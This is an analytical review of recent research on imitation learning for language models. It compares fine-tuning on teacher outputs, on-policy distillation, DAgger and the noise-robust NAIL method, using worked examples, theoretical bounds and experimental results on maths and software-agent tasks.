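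A demonstration helps only if it shows the plain answer, which happens for a given question once in 100,000 demonstrations. The learner has to guess on all other questions, so after N demonstrations its average gap is

½ × (1 − 0.00001)^N.

Reducing this to 0.05 takes about 230,000 demonstrations, but 2,300 would be enough if the teacher always gave the plain answer. Zhang and colleagues give a general lower bound on the gap of order C log|Π|/N, capped at one point. C is the largest ratio, over all answers, of the probability under the best policy in the learner's class to the probability under the teacher. C is 100 in the example and 1 if the class contains an optimal teacher, so this barrier exists only under misspecification.

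On-policy distillation avoids the barrier in this example. The learner tries one of the plain answers, and the teacher gives it a probability of 0.01 if it is correct and zero if it isn't. One score is enough to determine the correct answer to a question, so about 2,300 scored answers are enough in total.

However, this advantage comes from the kind of feedback as much as from the interaction. In a one-step task, the learner's answer doesn't affect which question comes next. If the learner could only ask the teacher for an answer, as in DAgger, each query would give it another demonstration, and 99 per cent of these demonstrations would show the elegant answer. An offline learner that knew the teacher's probabilities for both plain answers to each recorded question would also need only about 2,300 questions. The result therefore applies mainly to teachers that reveal probabilities, and less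 to human experts, who usually just name an action.

The learner must also be able to find good answers to submit. Zhang and colleagues prove a guarantee for scored answers, but it depends on how often the starting model already produces the answers of the policy it should learn. If the model produces them once in 10,000 attempts, the learner may again need a very large amount of data.

### When the teacher's score agrees with the reward

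A teacher can earn full marks and still score the learner's attempts badly, since it may never write such answers itself. Zhang and colleagues state a condition under which its scores are useful. They split the score of an answer into three parts:

score = α × reward + other preferences + a constant for each question.

The number α measures how strongly the score reflects the reward. Suppose the learner's average score is within ε of the best in its class. Let δ be the most that any policy this close to the best can gain from the teacher's other preferences, compared with the policy that earns the most reward. The learner's reward is then at most (ε + δ)/α below the best.

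Suppose a correct answer scores 2 more than a wrong one, so α = 2, and training stops with ε = 0.1. The teacher also scores short answers higher. If this preference can raise the average score of a near-optimal policy by up to δ = 0.3, the bound is (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.2. The teacher's score is more reliable if the learner can only solve problems at length. All the learner's good policies then produce long answers, so the preference hardly distinguishes between them, δ is close to zero, and the bound falls to about 0.05.

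The condition depends on the hidden reward, so nobody can check it from the teacher's scores alone. The researchers estimated the bound for two 7-billion-parameter teachers, each paired with the same 1.5-billion-parameter learner, using 162 saved versions of the learner and their actual accuracy. The teacher with the smaller estimated bound, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, raised the learner's accuracy from 25.0 to 32.8 per cent, while the other raised it to 27.1 per cent. This agrees with the theory, but the comparison covers only two teachers, and the estimates came from the same training runs whose success they were meant to explain.

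### Fine-tuning with a teacher the learner can represent

If misspecification is the main reason to query a teacher, querying should have no advantage when the learner can represent the teacher exactly. Zhang and colleagues set up this case by training a model with reinforcement learning and then using the trained model to teach the original. They used three tasks: Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target; GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; and DeepScaleR, a collection of harder ones.

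In all three, fine-tuning on the teacher's answers matched the teacher's accuracy. On-policy distillation from the same teacher was neither more accurate nor faster. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell by at most half a point.

Fine-tuning did much worse with data from outside the model family. For GSM8K, the outside teacher was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which solves over 95 per cent of the problems. The learner remained well below that, and its general knowledge score fell by more than two points. For Countdown, the outside data were reference solutions instead of a teacher model's answers.

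The tests support half of the argument. They show that fine-tuning can be enough when the class contains the teacher and can fall short when the teacher is too different. They don't show that on-policy distillation would have closed the gap, because no run used it with the outside teachers. The teachers from reinforcement learning had also started from the learner's own weights, so their answers were probably close to what the learner already wrote. That similarity, rather than realizability, could be why cloning was easy.

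### Experts whose recordings contain mistakes

Sriraman and colleagues still assume that the class contains the right policy, but their learner sees only a noisy expert and has to match the clean one. At each step, the noisy expert takes the clean expert's action with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution. Adam Block, one of the researchers, also co-authored the log-loss theorem.

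Suppose a lap has 30 gates followed by a fork. The learner knows the right action at every gate but not which way to turn at the fork. Any wrong action at a gate leads to a field with no exit. If the noisy expert errs at each gate with probability 0.2, it reaches the fork on about one lap in 800 (0.8³⁰), so an offline learner needs hundreds of recordings to see the fork even once. A learner that drives itself reaches the fork on every lap. The expert labels the fork correctly four times out of five, so a few laps are enough to find the right turn.

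In this example, the noise is harmful mainly because it moves the recorded laps away from useful states. A wrong label on the learner's own lap affects only that label, not the states the lap visits.

The general theorem for offline learners is an upper bound. It assumes that the learner knows the noise level and the noise distribution, and that it picks the policy whose noisy version best explains the recordings. Compared with a clean expert, the bound on the squared Hellinger distance to the clean expert grows by a factor of order

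(1 + ηκ)(1 − η)^(−H−2).

κ limits how much more probability the noise can give to an action than the policies do, and it is 1 for deterministic policies. For η = 0.2 and H = 31, the power is about 1,580 and the whole factor about 1,900. The researchers also construct tasks with κ = 1 where a factor of order η(1 − η)^(−H−1), about 250 here, is unavoidable. So the upper bound may be several times too large at this horizon, but the factor must grow exponentially with H on some tasks.

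The damage depends mostly on the product of η and H. The power is only about 3 if η is 1/31, but almost 8 billion if η stays at 0.2 and H rises to 100.

### Polynomial guarantees from noisy labels

The query algorithm NAIL (Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning) updates its weights on the candidate policies after each labelled lap, like the whole-lap version of DAgger that Li and Zhang analysed. But NAIL gives more weight to policies whose noisy versions would have been more likely to produce the labels.

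A variant, NAILGUN, always takes the action with the largest total weight, so that correct labels outweigh wrong ones. It doesn't require knowledge of the noise, but the clean expert must be deterministic, and the noise must be rare enough and spread widely enough over the actions that it can't be mistaken for the expert's choice.

The table shows how many episodes the bounds require for a squared distance of 0.1 with η = 0.2, in multiples of log|Π| and omitting constants. For NAILGUN, the noise is uniform over seven actions.

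| Data | Assumptions | H = 31 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Known noise | 630,000 | 3 trillion |
| Queries, NAIL | Known noise | 150,000 | 1.6 million |
| Demonstrations | Known noise, deterministic expert | 19,000 | 92 billion |
| Queries, NAILGUN | Unknown noise, deterministic expert | 17 | 17 |

NAIL's advantage is modest at 31 steps and very large at 100. For deterministic experts, queries remove the dependence on the horizon H. NAIL's bound grows with H², but the lower bound for queries grows only with H, so a better algorithm may exist.

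Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) had already proved in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* that offline learning from a noisy expert can require exponentially many samples in H, while learning with queries avoids this exponential dependence. Their algorithm, RAVIOLI, requests a label only when the expert's preferred action is still uncertain. The number of queries depends on the expert's margin, the difference in probability between its most likely action and the next one. An expert who steers left 60 per cent of the time and right 40 per cent has a margin of 0.2. Small margins add to the bound only in states on the noiseless expert's own path, not in those that only the learner or the noisy expert visits. Sriraman and colleagues extend the separation to arbitrary policy classes and tasks.

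### Tests on sums and word problems

In their main experiment, a small transformer adds 31 numbers modulo 7 and writes down the running total after each one. The teacher does this almost perfectly. To make the teacher noisy, the researchers replace each total by a random digit with probability 0.2, and make every total after the first wrong one random. Only about one demonstration in 340 then has no visible errors.

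The practical version of NAIL differs from ordinary on-policy distillation mainly in that, during training, the learner always writes its most likely token instead of drawing tokens at random. With the noisy teacher, this version reached perfect accuracy, while cloning and ordinary on-policy distillation learned nothing useful from 3 million examples. With a clean teacher, cloning learned fastest.

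The rules of the experiment explain much of this pattern. If the learner wrote a wrong total, the teacher's feedback on the rest of the answer was random. A learner that draws tokens at random makes such errors more often, so it got less useful feedback. Feedback after an error was random even when the noise level was zero, which put the query methods at a disadvantage because the clean demonstrations contained no errors. A real teacher might notice the mistake and help the learner correct it.

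The second test used GSM8K, with a teacher of 1 billion parameters and a learner of 270 million. The researchers made the teacher noisy by raising its temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more probable, and its accuracy fell from 60 per cent to zero. Cloning and ordinary on-policy distillation then failed completely. The paper's main text says that only the reverse-KL version of NAIL was effective, but its appendix reports that both versions raised the learner's accuracy above its initial 9 per cent.

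With the cleaner teacher, every on-policy method clearly beat cloning. But the learner was about a quarter of the teacher's size, so misspecification could explain this result at least as well as noise could.

### A disagreement about shared architectures

Sriraman and colleagues offer noise as an explanation for cases where misspecification can't be the cause. Citing Agarwal and colleagues and Thinking Machines, they write that on-policy distillation beats fine-tuning even when the teacher and learner share an architecture. Zhang and colleagues found no such advantage in their three tasks.

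The cited evidence is weaker than this suggests. Agarwal and colleagues use learners smaller than the teacher in all their main experiments. They describe a test of distillation between models of the same size as promising, but it is a side result. In Thinking Machines' 70 per cent result, the on-policy teacher had the learner's architecture, but the fine-tuning data came from a different model with 32 billion parameters, so the comparison changed the teacher as well as the method. The company also distilled a model trained by reinforcement learning back into the model it had started from, in 7 to 10 times fewer steps than the original training took, but that run had no fine-tuning baseline.

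Another result from Thinking Machines does count against fine-tuning. Qwen3-32B became worse at following instructions when it was trained on its own answers, although it began as a perfect copy of its teacher. The company suggests that each batch of answers differs slightly from the model's true distribution, and that the resulting small updates accumulate. This would be a fault of the optimisation, which sample complexity bounds do not cover. Zhang and colleagues saw very little forgetting when they fine-tuned on answers from a related teacher, but they measured general knowledge instead of instruction-following.

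The two 2026 papers disagree less in their data than in their conclusions. With a clean teacher and a learner that could represent it, both found cloning at least as good as on-policy distillation. They differ mainly in these respects:

- **The target.** Zhang and colleagues ask the learner to match the teacher it sees. Sriraman and colleagues ask it to match a better expert behind the noise.
- **The amount of noise.** The teachers in the first paper came straight from reinforcement learning, with no added errors. The second paper corrupted a fifth of all steps, or used a teacher that got every problem wrong.
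- **How the learner writes.** Zhang and colleagues tested only the version that draws tokens at random, which also failed with the noisy teacher in the modular-addition test.

The noise theory allows both outcomes. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, the power in the offline bound is 2.7 if the teacher makes a harmful error on one token in 1,000, and about 24,000 if it makes one on every 100. Teachers with few harmful errors would therefore lead to the results that Zhang and colleagues found. Neither group measured the rate of harmful errors in an ordinary teacher. This rate is hard to define because an unusual token may be harmless and a model can correct itself later.

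### DAgger for software agents

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) tested expert queries on longer tasks. The agents had to fix bugs in real software over many turns of searching files, editing code and running commands. The teacher was a coding model with 30 billion parameters, and the learners had 4 and 8 billion.

The researchers used the variant of DAgger in which the expert takes over at random for a shrinking share of the steps, and they treated each whole turn as a step. The learner trains on the expert's labels with log loss. In a second version, the learner starts each task and the expert finishes it. The researchers named this version after AggreVaTe, although it doesn't estimate action-values.

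These are the shares of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software faults, of which the researchers could run 466:

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning on successful teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Learner starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
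| DAgger with mixed turns | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger leads on-policy distillation by about 17 or 18 tasks. Each rate has a sampling error of around 2 points, so the order of the middle rows is uncertain, but DAgger came first for both learners.

DAgger's advantage over on-policy distillation was larger early in training. After 3,000 examples, the smaller learner solved 20 per cent of a 100-task subset with DAgger and 13 per cent with on-policy distillation. A weak learner acting alone soon gets stuck, and the teacher then labels hopeless situations. When the teacher takes some of the turns, the learner sees more of the later stages of a task.

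Li and colleagues also measured how far the smaller learner's choices were from the teacher's on the learner's own runs. With fine-tuning, the reverse KL divergence fell from 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to about 0.126, while with DAgger it stayed near 0.10. This is fairly direct evidence of covariate shift, because the fine-tuned model moved away from its teacher in the states it reached itself while training continued on states the teacher reached. The experiment can't show whether the long horizon, the size of the learner or the teacher's mistakes caused the shift, since all three were present.

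### Reward learning in the same settings

None of these experiments includes a method that learns a reward from demonstrations. The reinforcement learning baseline for the software agents used the true outcome as its reward, based on whether the repaired program passed its tests. Thinking Machines note a link to inverse reinforcement learning, because on-policy distillation treats the teacher's log-probabilities as a reward. But the teacher must score text that the learner generates to provide that reward, so the method still depends on expert queries.

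The closest theoretical result for misspecified learners is the guarantee for GUITAR, which holds even when the policy class does not contain the expert's policy, as long as the class's completeness error is small. Zhang and colleagues point out that such results usually assume a finite reward class that contains the true reward, and that developers rarely use inverse reinforcement learning to train language models.

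When the expert is noisy, a learner that matches the averages in the recordings is guaranteed to do only as well as that expert. If a lap earns a point only for 30 correct gates and the correct turn at the fork, an expert with an error rate of 0.2 succeeds about once in 1,000 laps, so matching its return would be almost worthless. Syed and Schapire's MWAL algorithm can outperform a poor expert, but the engineer has to know in advance which features of the task are good.
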